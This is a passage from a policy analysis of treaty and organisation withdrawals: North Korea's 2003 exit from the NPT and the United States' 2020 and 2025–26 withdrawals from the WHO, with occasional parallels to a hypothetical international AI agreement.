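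A more generous approach is to treat the statement of 10 January as a new notice. Disarmament Diplomacy calculates that the withdrawal would then have taken effect on 10 April 2003, but calls even this reading disputable. North Korea announced that it was leaving at once, relying on a notice from ten years earlier, rather than that it would leave in three months. Under Helfer's general rule, a state that skips a required step has not left, so the announcement would be ineffective.

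The practical reply is that every government knew from 10 January that North Korea was leaving the treaty and what reasons it gave. By 10 April North Korea had not changed its mind, and the other parties had received their three months' notice. North Korea's mistake about the date arguably did them no harm that would justify keeping it in the treaty for decades.

Another objection concerns North Korea's stated reasons. A state can leave the NPT only over extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty, and a general complaint about American hostility does not obviously qualify. The threat of nuclear attack fits better, since a state that joins the treaty gives up the weapon it might have used to deter such an attack. In any case, the withdrawal clause lets the departing state decide whether the events qualify.

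North Korea counted its notice period from 1993 but based much of its justification for leaving on what the United States had done since. This was a problem because the treaty required three months' notice of the events that justified leaving. North Korea could rely on its 1993 notice only if the events it listed then supported the exit, and it had to give new notice if it was relying on later events.

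| Reading | Date of exit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The 1993 notice resumed with one day left | 11 January 2003 | No rule allows a state to suspend a notice, and the other parties got one day's warning |
| The statement of 10 January was a new notice | 10 April 2003 | North Korea did not present it as one |
| North Korea never gave valid notice | None | North Korea has acted as a non-party ever since |

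North Korea cut the seals and expelled the inspectors in December 2002, before any of these dates. It therefore broke its safeguards agreement while still bound by it, and leaving the treaty afterwards could not undo that breach. The date matters more for the bombs North Korea built later. All of them violated the NPT if the exit never took effect, but none did if it took effect in January or April 2003.

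### Why the other parties left the question open

The parties to the NPT have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. North Korea did not attend their 2005 review conference, the first since the withdrawal, and the chair held its nameplate aside so that nobody had to decide whether the country was still a party. United Nations documents continued to list it among the parties, with a note that its status was uncertain.

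The International Peace Institute offers several explanations for this reluctance. If North Korea returns, it may be better that nobody officially recorded a departure that others could copy. Acknowledging the exit would also force the other parties to choose a response. Doing nothing would suggest that a state may develop the basis for a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. Punishing the exit would raise questions about their legal authority to do so, since Article X affirms a right to leave. They would also have to acknowledge that a former non-nuclear member now has the bomb, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

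By 2026 some accounts had become more definite. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, written during that year's review conference, describes North Korea as a party that claims to have left, by a move that the other parties do not recognise as legally valid. The formal practice of setting North Korea's nameplate aside is more cautious. It does not amount to a ruling that the withdrawal notice was void, and a government that thought the exit took effect in April 2003 could accept it.

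A drawback of leaving the matter open was that North Korea could offer its return to the NPT as a concession. In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, it promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the treaty and to safeguards. The other governments were bargaining to restore a membership that, in their own view of the law, North Korea might never have lost.

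### The referral and the Security Council

On 6 January, the Board threatened to refer North Korea to the Security Council. It then postponed a meeting planned for late January, reportedly at South Korea's request, while Russian and South Korean envoys sought a settlement in Pyongyang without success. Russia said on 4 February that "internationalising" the question would be counterproductive, but the Board made the referral on 12 February. North Korea could not argue its case at the meeting because it had given up its IAEA membership in 1994.

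The Security Council discussed North Korea on 9 April, the day before a three-month notice given on 10 January would have run out. Members expressed concern but adopted no resolution. Russia, which has a veto, had opposed bringing the matter to the Council. The United States had wanted the Council to take it up, but John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, had said in January that Washington did not seek sanctions in the near term. North Korea's ambassador to the UN had told reporters within hours of the withdrawal that his government would treat any economic sanctions as a declaration of war. The Council could have made a statement about the legal doubts surrounding the exit, but its members did not agree to make one.

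Within months of North Korea's withdrawal, the United States reported signs of activity at the Radiochemical Laboratory and suspected that workers were beginning to reprocess the stored fuel. In February 2005 North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons. It unloaded the reactor again that year, and analysts estimated that the fuel could have yielded enough plutonium for one to three devices. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The explosion was small, probably under one kiloton, but it confirmed that the programme was meant to produce weapons.

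This time the Council acted within days. In Resolution 1718, it condemned the test and imposed sanctions, including embargoes on some goods and equipment, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding. It also demanded that North Korea retract its "announcement of withdrawal" and return to the NPT. With that wording, the Council could object to the exit without saying whether it had taken effect.

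The Council also decided that North Korea must comply with the obligations of NPT parties and the terms of its safeguards agreement. From October 2006, North Korea had those duties under the UN Charter whether or not it was still in the treaty. A state that leaves the NPT by giving notice is still bound by a Chapter VII decision. The Council could have imposed the same duties in February 2003, when North Korea had not yet tested a nuclear device, but it did so only after the test. North Korea did not comply.

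### Attempts to make leaving more costly

Governments began looking for ways to discourage further withdrawals well before North Korea's first nuclear test. At the 2005 review conference, the European Union proposed that nuclear material and equipment acquired for peaceful purposes should remain under safeguards and restricted to peaceful use after a state left the treaty. The conference ended without any substantive agreement.

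The 2010 conference agreed on a final document, but its text on withdrawal mostly records disagreement. The parties reaffirmed the right to leave and noted divergent views about how other rules of international law affect it. They also noted, without committing any state to these views, that "many" states held a withdrawing state responsible for earlier violations, and that "numerous" states accepted that suppliers could write return or dismantling clauses into their contracts.

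In September 2009, more than six years after North Korea announced its withdrawal and four months after its second nuclear test, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1887. The resolution affirms that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing, and it encourages exporters to reserve the right to have what they supplied returned. It also commits the Council to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay, which the Council had been slow to do in 2003. The permanent members can still disagree about a withdrawal when they discuss it.

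Requiring North Korea to return supplied equipment would also have had little effect. The Soviet Union had provided its first research reactor, which inspectors had covered since 1977, but the reactor that produced its plutonium was a North Korean design and ran on uranium from North Korean mines. The International Peace Institute concludes that such conditions work only to the extent that a state's programme depended on outside help and still does. They could seriously hurt a government that buys its reactors and fuel abroad. For the same reason, requiring states that left an AI agreement to return imported computing hardware would have little effect on a state that could make its own.

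None of these efforts changed the text of Article X. Most observers fear that opening the treaty to one amendment would invite others, and that the whole bargain might collapse. For example, parties that want faster disarmament could ask for concessions in return for accepting a narrower right to leave.

The NPT's amendment procedure is a further obstacle to a stricter withdrawal rule. Article VIII requires approval by a majority of all parties, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board at the time. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A government that wanted to keep its exit open could decline to ratify, so the stricter rule would mostly bind states with no plans to leave. Proposals since 2003 have therefore left Article X unchanged and relied instead on the Security Council and on contracts between suppliers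 and buyers.

### The 2026 review conference

A United Nations description of the review conference held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 listed "measures to address withdrawal from the Treaty" among the issues the parties would consider. They adopted no measures, because the conference ended without a substantive outcome, the third in a row to do so. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, decided not to put his last draft forward. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran, which Iran refused to accept.

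The drafts' treatment of North Korea shows how far the parties were from tightening the rules. Viet's first draft repeated the conference's concern about the country's nuclear weapons and said that they undermined the non-proliferation regime. The next version omitted that clause, and several delegations objected. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that a paragraph on the denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula survived until the third revision, but that Viet circulated a text without it at midnight before the last day.

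Flatoff and Kimball write that he apparently removed it because of Russian objections. In January 2003 the Russian foreign ministry had warned that North Korea's withdrawal would substantially harm international legal instruments. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the South Korean delegate regretted that the document could not convey "even a simple message" on the subject.

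The next review conference is due in 2031, with preparatory meetings from 2028. If Iran acted on its parliament's bills and gave notice of withdrawal before then, the other parties would have the same Article X as in 2003, plus a Security Council promise to meet promptly.

### What the exit gained and what it cost

North Korea left a treaty that forbade it nuclear weapons and then built some, so it is easy to conclude that leaving worked. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that by January 2025 it had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. The dispute over its 1992 plutonium accounts was never resolved.

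Much of this did not depend on the exit. North Korea already had the reactor, the laboratory and some 8,000 rods of used fuel. It could reprocess the fuel unobserved because the inspectors had left on 31 December, ten days before it declared that it was out of the treaty. It could have stayed in the NPT, kept them out and made the same plutonium. The exit gave it a legal argument that it no longer owed anyone an inspection and that its weapons broke no promise, and later it could offer to come back. Those were real advantages in negotiation, but small compared with having the fuel.

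The penalties North Korea faced are just as hard to attribute to its withdrawal. Fuel oil shipments stopped in November 2002 because of the enrichment allegation, before North Korea left the NPT. The Security Council imposed no sanctions in 2003 for the withdrawal itself. It first imposed sanctions after the 2006 nuclear test and added far heavier ones in 2016 and 2017, each time in response to nuclear or missile tests. North Korea also recovered some of what it had lost. In 2007 it closed its nuclear facilities and began to dismantle them while IAEA inspectors monitored the work, and it received substantial quantities of fuel oil and the return of funds frozen in a Macao bank. In 2008 the United States removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. That arrangement broke down too, partly over whether North Korea had declared all its nuclear material, and a second nuclear test and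 further sanctions followed in 2009.

The sanctions on North Korea would discourage a state from following it, but they came when it showed that it had a bomb. The events of 2003 would do little to deter a government that planned to leave without testing one. That government would still need North Korea's other advantages, above all a weapons programme that could run without foreign suppliers. It also could not count on gaining security guarantees by leaving. North Korea demanded a non-aggression treaty in January 2003 and still did not have one when it tested its first bomb.

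## The United States' notice to leave the WHO, 2020 to 2021

In July 2020, President Donald Trump's administration gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO, although the WHO had made no finding against the country. The administration objected to how the WHO had treated China, where COVID-19 first appeared. Trump thought the organisation had been slow to warn the world and too ready to take the Chinese government's word. North Korea gave notice to keep inspectors out, whereas the United States wanted a body to be tougher on another member. A body that declared an AI halt could lose members for the same reason, if a government believed it was too lenient with a rival's developers.

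### The emergency declaration of January 2020

The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), the report of a review the WHO's members later ordered, identifies three sources of the news. Health officials in Taiwan emailed to ask about media reports, a disease-monitoring network circulated a translated news article, and the WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission. None of these was a report from the Chinese government to the WHO. The WHO asked China for verification on 3 January and alerted all governments on 5 January.

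The highest alert the WHO's director-general can issue is a declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern". He makes the final decision, but the International Health Regulations, binding rules adopted in 2005, require him to consult a committee of experts first and allow the affected state to present its case to them.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, convened the committee on 22 January, two days after Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was passing between people. The members held "divergent views", according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), and advised that day that the outbreak did not yet qualify. They were still divided after a second day of discussion. The chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that half the members had wanted a declaration, according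 to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020).

Tedros then travelled to China. On 30 January the committee met again and recommended declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee did not recommend travel restrictions, and it welcomed the Chinese leadership's "commitment to transparency" (WHO, 2020). Ravelo (2020) reported in *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency* that Tedros said the declaration was no reflection on how China had handled the epidemic.

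### The American charges and the Panel's findings

Trump set out his case most fully in a four-page letter to Tedros on 18 May 2020. He made more than a dozen charges of widely varying quality (Trump 2020).

The charge of delay is the best supported. The Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before Tedros declared one. The WHO had warned that the virus might spread between people, but the Panel thought it could have told governments to assume that this was happening until the evidence showed otherwise.

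How much difference those eight days made is unclear. Most governments did little even after the declaration, and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Medical Xpress (2021), covering the findings, reported a remark that an earlier declaration might have led to the same outcome because countries were so inactive. The United States was among the slow countries. Seven Democratic senators, in a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2020), noted that the WHO shipped over 1.4 million diagnostic tests to laboratories around the world in February, while the United States distributed fewer than 4,000.

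Some of Trump's other charges don't fit the Panel's chronology. He wrote that the WHO had ignored credible reports of the virus in early December 2019 "or even earlier". But the first confirmed patients the Panel describes entered hospital from 16 December, and doctors sent a sample to a private laboratory on 24 December. He also wrote that Taiwan had given the WHO information showing human-to-human transmission, and that the WHO had kept it from the world. In the Panel's account, Taiwan's officials had seen the media reports and were asking for information. Courthouse News (2020) counted at least two falsehoods in the letter and found little new in it.

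Trump misdescribed one of the WHO's statements. He said that on 14 January the WHO had reaffirmed China's claim that people could not transmit the virus to each other. In the passage he quoted, the WHO reported only that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" that they did. That statement was still a poor guide for governments, for the reason the Panel gave.

The most serious charge was that Tedros did not declare an emergency on 22 January because China's president, Xi Jinping, had pressed him not to. Trump said only that Xi had "reportedly" done so. The split in the committee is enough to explain the delay, since it gave Tedros a reason to wait. It doesn't rule out pressure, because he could have declared an emergency anyway. The Panel was poorly placed to settle the question because it said it did not intend to assign blame. PBS reported that Tedros had also chosen the Panel's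 two chairs, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who picked the other members. That is a reason to give the Panel's criticisms of the WHO more weight than anything it left out.

On travel and access, the Panel mostly blamed the 2005 regulations, which it said "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". They prohibit unnecessary interference with travel and trade, and they set conditions that a director-general must meet before acting on an emergency. Trump was angry that the WHO had opposed his restrictions on travel from China. He contrasted Tedros with Gro Harlem Brundtland, who as director-general during the 2003 SARS outbreak had advised against travel to southern China and openly criticised Beijing, but she did so before the regulations existed.

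Trump also complained that an international team had reached China only on 16 February and Wuhan only at the end of its visit. The WHO can send experts into a country only with the government's permission. It lacks a power like the IAEA's to demand a special inspection, and its members had been reluctant to grant it such a power.

This dependence on permission probably also explains some of the praise for China. *How to Keep the United States in the WHO*, by Harold Hongju Koh and Lawrence Gostin in Majalla, reports that WHO officials were deeply frustrated at how little data China was sharing and debated how to press for more without losing access. China could deny the WHO access to the outbreak without leaving the organisation, and in January 2020 that access mattered more than anything the United States could withhold.

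### The right to leave that Congress reserved in 1948

The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but the United States, unusually, secured a right to leave. Section 4 of the U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution Providing for membership and participation by the United States* (1948) reserves a right to withdraw "on a one-year notice", provided the country meets its financial obligations in full for the WHO's "current fiscal year".

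Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who proposed the reservation in 1947, wanted only 90 days' notice. In *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, a study for Congress, Salaam-Blyther, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) explain that Congress wanted the reservation because the WHO's assembly of member states can amend its constitution by a two-thirds vote, and Congress did not want to be bound by amendments it disliked. They add that some people thought 90 days was too short and possibly contrary to customary international law, so the negotiators settled on a year.

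President Truman enclosed the resolution with the American acceptance of the constitution. The UN Secretary-General was unsure whether a conditional acceptance was effective and asked the WHO's assembly to decide. Some delegates criticised the condition, and some suggested that every member should have the same right to withdraw. On 2 July 1948 the assembly unanimously recognised the American ratification as valid. The Soviet bloc had no such condition when it tried to leave the next year, and the director-general refused to accept its withdrawal. The journal article *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2020) concludes that the assembly's vote gives strong legal grounds for treating the American right as valid.

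The condition about money was harder to apply. Vandenberg's wording suited a 90-day notice period, which would usually begin and end in one financial year. Congress lengthened the notice period to a year but kept the wording. The WHO's financial year is the calendar year, so notice given in July 2020 ends in the next financial year, and it is unclear whether "current" means the year of the notice or the year of the exit. On either reading the United States had to pay something, and Trump had already stopped paying. Jean Galbraith argued in Just Security's *The US Cannot Withdraw from the WHO Without First Paying Its Dues* that Trump could freeze the dues or leave, but could not lawfully do both.

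It was also unclear whether American law allowed the president to withdraw alone, because the resolution in which Congress authorised membership does not specify this. Presidents have left other organisations without asking Congress, but no court has ruled on the practice. In July 2020 the House of Representatives passed a spending bill that would have barred using its funds to withdraw from the WHO.

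### From the funding freeze to the notice

Trump began criticising the WHO in late March 2020 and announced on 14 April that he was halting its funding while his administration reviewed its conduct. In remarks published by the White House, he said the United States contributed $400 million to $500 million a year and China about $40 million. Salaam-Blyther and colleagues put the compulsory American dues for 2020 at about $120 million, or 22 per cent of the WHO's core budget, and voluntary American payments at an average of $262 million a year since 2012.

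The letter of 18 May came on the first day of the WHO's annual assembly. Trump posted it on Twitter that night, according to Michigan Public (2020). He wrote that if the WHO did not commit to "major substantive improvements" within 30 days, he would make the funding freeze permanent and reconsider American membership. He asked the organisation to demonstrate its independence from China but named no specific reform.

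On 29 May, only 11 days into the 30-day deadline, Trump announced that he was "terminating" the relationship because the WHO had refused to make the reforms that his officials had described to it. An ultimatum works by giving the other side a way to avoid the penalty, but the publicly stated terms were vague, and the WHO lost nearly two-thirds of the time it had to meet them. Tedros replied that he wished the collaboration to continue.

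The announcement in May had no legal effect on membership. The United States formally notified the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, of its withdrawal on 6 July 2020. His spokesman, Dujarric (2020), gave the exit date as 6 July 2021 in *Note to Correspondents in answer to questions regarding the World Health Organization* and said that Guterres was checking with the WHO whether the United States had met the conditions for leaving. By the end of July, the United States owed about $99 million, including almost $58 million for the current year.

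The United States was still a full member during the notice period, but it began to withdraw its money and people at once. In September the State Department said it would redirect about $62 million in unpaid dues to the UN's general budget, though it later carried the money over to the next year. It also said it would bring home or reassign the American health officials working at the WHO. It promised up to $108 million for a few programmes in which it said no other partner could do what the WHO did, including polio eradication and health aid in Libya and Syria. The WHO could do little about the unpaid dues, because its assembly can suspend a member's vote only once the arrears equal two years' contributions.

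### Whether the threat changed the WHO

Trump's 30-day ultimatum cannot have produced the call for an independent review, the most obvious candidate for an American success. The assembly that was meeting when he sent his letter called for an impartial, independent and comprehensive review of the response to the pandemic, in a resolution that led to the Panel. Trump cited that resolution in the letter itself, saying that the WHO's failures had driven members to it. DW's *Trump warns of permanent WHO funding cut* (2020) likewise reported that calls for an independent evaluation came before the ultimatum. Even Xi backed a review, provided that the WHO led it.

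The funding freeze is more likely than the notice to have influenced the review, because it came a month before the assembly. It may have made other governments keener to show that the WHO could examine itself. Yet many of them wanted a review for their own reasons, and officials from the European Union, New Zealand and elsewhere had criticised the freeze. Tedros briefed members on the review on 9 July, three days after the American notice, but he was carrying out an instruction the assembly had given him in May.

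If the threat had worked, the WHO would probably have become quicker to act and less dependent on the goodwill of the state where an outbreak begins. In 2021 the Panel recommended changes of this kind, which addressed Trump's complaints more directly than his letter had. It wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without the government's approval, and its experts to have standing visas and short-notice access to sites. It also proposed raising members' dues to two-thirds of the core budget and limiting directors-general to a single seven-year term, so that they would have less need to please anyone.

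But the WHO could not adopt them without the agreement of its members, including China. The Panel counted at least 11 panels and commissions that had urged better pandemic preparations since 2009, in 16 reports, and found that governments had never carried out most of the recommendations. At first, governments did little more with the Panel's own recommendations. A year later, the chairs wrote in The Independent Panel's *Transforming or tinkering* (2022) that political attention was flagging. In *No Time to Gamble*, Clark and Sirleaf (2024) reported "some progress" and blamed weak political leadership and a "fraught and fractious multilateral system" for the lack of more.

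The United States had been back for more than three years by then, so its absence doesn't explain the slow pace. Trump's threat seems to have changed little because it was directed at the WHO's staff, while the powers he accused them of failing to use belonged to governments. A member that wanted the WHO to have those powers would have done better to stay and argue for them. The seven Democratic senators took roughly this position in June 2020. They shared the concern that the WHO had not pressed China hard enough and asked Tedros to explain his praise for Beijing, but they opposed leaving.

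### How a year's notice let an election decide

In July 2020 Joe Biden, then the presumptive Democratic candidate for president, promised to reverse the decision on his first day in office, according to Lee's *US notifies UN of withdrawal from World Health Organization*. On 20 January 2021, the day he took office, his government sent Guterres a two-paragraph letter retracting the notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2021) records the retraction as effective immediately. The withdrawal had 167 days left to run, so the United States had never ceased to be a member. The new government also committed to meeting its financial obligations, according to Devex's *On his first day in office, Biden retracts US withdrawal from WHO*. Nobody therefore had to decide whether a notice could take effect while the dues were unpaid.

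Because the notice period was a year, it had not run out when Biden took office, and he needed only a letter to keep the country in the WHO. Under Vandenberg's original 90 days, the exit would have taken effect on 4 October 2020, a month before the election. Under the NPT's three months, it would have taken effect two days later. Even six months, a common term in other treaties, would have run out on 6 January 2021, two weeks before Biden's inauguration. In any of these cases, he would have had to bring the country back in, which, as Salaam-Blyther and colleagues point out, might have required a new act of Congress or the consent of the Senate.

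Trump gave notice with less than seven months of his term left, so the required year ran past the end of it. Had he given notice in his first three years, the year would have ended while he was still president, and no successor could have revoked the notice. He gave notice again in January 2025, two days after returning to office.

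## The United States' exit from the WHO, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump signed Executive Order 14155, which began the second American withdrawal from the WHO. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025), he repeated his 2020 complaints about COVID-19, the lack of reform and political influence. He also complained that China contributed nearly 90 per cent less than the United States despite having three times as many people.

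### The order and the notice year

Trump's order also revoked the letter in which Biden had retracted the 2020 notice. The United States still gave a new notice on 22 January 2025, although it could have argued, much as North Korea had in 2003, that the revocation revived the old notice. On 23 January, the United Nations announced that the withdrawal would take effect on 22 January 2026.

Cooperation mostly stopped at the start of that year. Trump told officials to pause all funding "with all practicable speed", recall American staff and contractors, and find other partners to take over the WHO's work. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later confirmed in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) that the government had stopped funding and withdrawn its people during the notice period. The government also suspended or ended hundreds of joint activities, according to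 an HHS fact sheet. The United States was still a full member in May 2025 but stayed away from the WHO's annual assembly that month, as Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over ‘Historic’ World Health Assembly* reported. In one exception, scientists from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took part in the 2025 consultation on the seasonal flu vaccine, according to Fletcher's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (2026).

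The WHO also acted before the exit date. Within two weeks of the notice, its Executive Board was considering cutting the next base budget from $5.3 billion to $4.9 billion, according to Dawn. In a planning paper, the WHO excluded the American share of members' dues (22 per cent) from its calculations, whether or not the United States still owed it.

Congress had wanted to prevent a sudden loss of this kind. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* quotes the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who explained in 1947 that a departing United States would pay its dues "so that we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements". The United States still owed its dues during the one-year notice period, but the WHO had no way to collect them.

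### How much the United States owes

Reports in January 2026 put the debt at between $133 million and $278 million, mostly for the same two years. The Associated Press report *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) gives the lowest figure, which it attributes to the WHO and says covers 2024 and 2025. Just Security breaks the same total down into a little over $3 million from 2023 and $65 million for each of the next two years. *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (Cullinan, 2026) gives $260.6 million for 2024 and 2025, which Fletcher divides into $130.3 million a year. The NPR report *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (GBH, 2026) gives $278 million for the same two years.

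The lowest figure, $133 million, is probably only half the debt. The WHO bills members partly in dollars and partly in Swiss francs. Its account for the United States (WHO, 2020) lists a bill of $57.9 million plus 59.1 million francs for that year, and Algeria's account (WHO, 2025) shows the same method in 2024 and 2025. Since $65 million is almost exactly half of $130.3 million, the $133 million total seems to leave out the francs. The $99 million that the United States owed in July 2020 was also only the dollar part, because the account lists another 99 million francs outstanding.

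NPR did not explain its higher figure. It may have included the remainder from 2023 and converted the francs at a later exchange rate. Roughly $260 million or $280 million is a better estimate of the whole debt than $133 million. About half of it dates from 2024, when Biden was president. Just Security notes that the United States often pays its dues to UN agencies late.

### Whether the exit is complete

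On 22 January 2026 the United States announced that it had completed its withdrawal. In *Joint Statement* (2026), Secretary of State Rubio and Health Secretary Kennedy described the country as having freed itself from the WHO's constraints. They also complained that the WHO would not hand over the American flag outside its Geneva headquarters because it had not approved the withdrawal.

The legal question is whether the United States had to pay its dues before leaving or could leave and still owe them. The answer depends on the 1948 resolution, in which Congress tied the right to leave to paying the dues for the "current fiscal year". A State Department official quoted by RNZ (2026) denied that this required payment before withdrawal. The department told NPR that it would pay nothing before leaving, because the WHO's failures had already cost Americans too much. Brett Schaefer of the American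 Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, argued that a sovereign country could leave regardless.

Just Security argues that payment is a condition of withdrawal, and this is the more convincing reading. When the other members accepted the American reservation in 1948, they also accepted its payment terms. If sovereignty alone allowed the United States to leave, the reservation would be pointless, since Congress wrote it on the understanding that the WHO constitution had no exit clause. The United States had paid for neither 2025, when it gave notice, nor 2026, when the notice period ended, so it matters little which was the "current" year.

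Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University who also directs a WHO centre, argued separately that under American law the president needs Congress's approval to leave, because the country joined through an act of Congress. *Trump May Face Lawsuit Over His Withdrawal of US From WHO* (Health Policy Watch, January 2025) reported that he was considering suing. A year later, in *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?* (Jerving, 2026), he said Trump was also violating federal law by leaving without paying the country's debts.

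Gostin's point about payment is the stronger of the two, because the 1948 resolution mentions payment but does not specify who may withdraw the country. Neither argument had any practical effect. Gostin told NPR that nothing was stopping the president, since there was no pending lawsuit and Congress was not acting.

Tedros left the decision to the WHO's members. In a report published that January, he asked them which year counted as current and whether payment was a condition of the right to leave. The Executive Board met in February and answered neither question. AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reported that Israel was the only one of the Board's 34 members to speak about the American exit. Israel said that the exit had already taken effect and that there was no valid reason to discuss it further. China, which was not on the Board, was astonished that so many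 governments stayed silent. In April, according to AFP's *U.S. still owes WHO* (2026), Tedros was still describing payment as a condition of withdrawal.

The assembly's members never voted on whether the withdrawal was valid, but in May one of its committees agreed, by consensus and without debate, to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 remained unpaid. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that the resolution treated the United States like nine developing countries that were also behind on their dues. Only members can vote, so the decision implies that the United States still belongs to the WHO. Gian Luca Burci, formerly the organisation's top lawyer, read it that way.

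Other records disagree on whether the United States is still a member. Just Security noted early in 2026 that the UN, which keeps the official list of parties to the WHO's constitution, still included the United States. The entry for the *Constitution of the World Health Organisation* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database gives 22 January 2026 as the date American membership ended. But Dutch officials recorded that date in February 2025, before anyone knew whether the United States would pay.

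Leaving the question open helps the WHO in practice, because a later American president could probably bring the country back as the Soviet bloc came back in the 1950s, by paying part of the missed dues and without a new accession. Meanwhile, in the WHO's view, the unpaid American dues grow every year.

### The WHO's losses and the members' response

The United States had been the WHO's largest donor. According to HHS, it gave an average of $111 million a year in compulsory dues and roughly $570 million a year in voluntary contributions. According to Cullinan, it gave $1.284 billion in 2022 and 2023 together and was supposed to give $750.9 million over the next two years. The WHO would not tell Health Policy Watch how much of the voluntary part of the $750.9 million it had received.

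WHO members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21 per cent below the $5.3 billion originally planned. The United States had been due to provide $750.9 million over the previous two years, which equals about two-thirds of that reduction. Its departure therefore explains much of the cut, but other governments were also reducing their aid.

The WHO then lost about a quarter of its staff. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a report from Taiwan, cites internal WHO documents obtained by Reuters, which show that 2,371 of the 9,401 staff employed at the start of 2025 left through layoffs and voluntary departures. The WHO merged its 76 headquarters departments into 34. It also lost American experts, because the United States had supplied hundreds of public health specialists.

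Most of the money the WHO lost did not depend on US membership. By HHS's averages, voluntary contributions made up more than four-fifths of US funding, and a government can stop those at any time without leaving. The United States also withheld its compulsory dues while it was undeniably a member. A body overseeing an AI halt could lose most of its income in the same way if it relied on voluntary contributions from a few rich governments, however long its notice period for withdrawal.

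The other members paid more but did not replace the American money. At their assembly in May 2025, they raised their dues by 20 per cent, the second such increase in a row (WHO, 2025). Governments and foundations pledged another $170 million there, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. The WHO chose not to divide the missing American share among the other members. By January 2026, Tedros had raised three-quarters of the budget for 2026 and 2027 and still needed $1.05 billion.

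China gained influence but filled less of the funding gap left by the United States than it had promised. Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reported that a new UN scale raised China's share of the dues from 15 to 20 per cent, and that Beijing was resisting the general increase in dues. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) found that China now owed more in dues than any other member but its voluntary donations had stayed low in 2025. China's vice-premier, Liu Guozhong, had promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 reported that seventeen months later there was still no record of any payment.

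China has also put forward a health official, Song Li, to succeed Tedros. The members will elect the next director-general at the May 2027 assembly, as Tedros told the Executive Board (WHO, 2026). The United States is due to lose its vote at that assembly. Trump left partly because he thought the WHO was too close to China, but by leaving he has given up most of his say over who runs it.

Members had already agreed in 2022 to raise dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31, up from 16 per cent in 2020–21. Tedros is asking for three more increases to reach that share. The increases would make the WHO less dependent on voluntary donors, but they would not have made the United States pay its dues.

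### What the United States lost

The clearest American loss is in influenza surveillance. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that the United States would no longer take part in the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, through which laboratories share the data and virus samples used for each year's flu vaccines. American officials gave differing accounts of how complete the break would be. An HHS official said limited work on the flu vaccine might continue in February 2026, while the State Department told NPR that the country would not join regular WHO events.

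The administration planned to get information directly from other governments instead. According to Fletcher, by January 2026 it had signed about 15 bilateral health agreements, mostly with African countries and worth an estimated $16 billion. Officials would not tell the Associated Press how many arrangements it had for sharing outbreak data, and acknowledged that they had not yet solved the problem of lost access.

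Gostin doubted that the United States could reach agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries, or with China at all. That is a serious weakness in a policy inspired by COVID-19, since China was the country whose data Trump most wanted in 2020. Doctors Without Borders also objected. One of its policy directors said State Department officials had openly made health aid depend on countries' willingness to strike a minerals deal.

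The United States kept some of its ties. Schaefer pointed out that it still worked with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and with UNAIDS. It also remained in the Pan American Health Organization, which doubles as the WHO's regional office for the Americas, although Fletcher (2026) reports in *Argentina* that it owed that body $136.5 million. Schaefer supported leaving the WHO, but he hoped it would let Americans keep using its system for spotting outbreaks from public sources, which he thought would be very hard to rebuild elsewhere.

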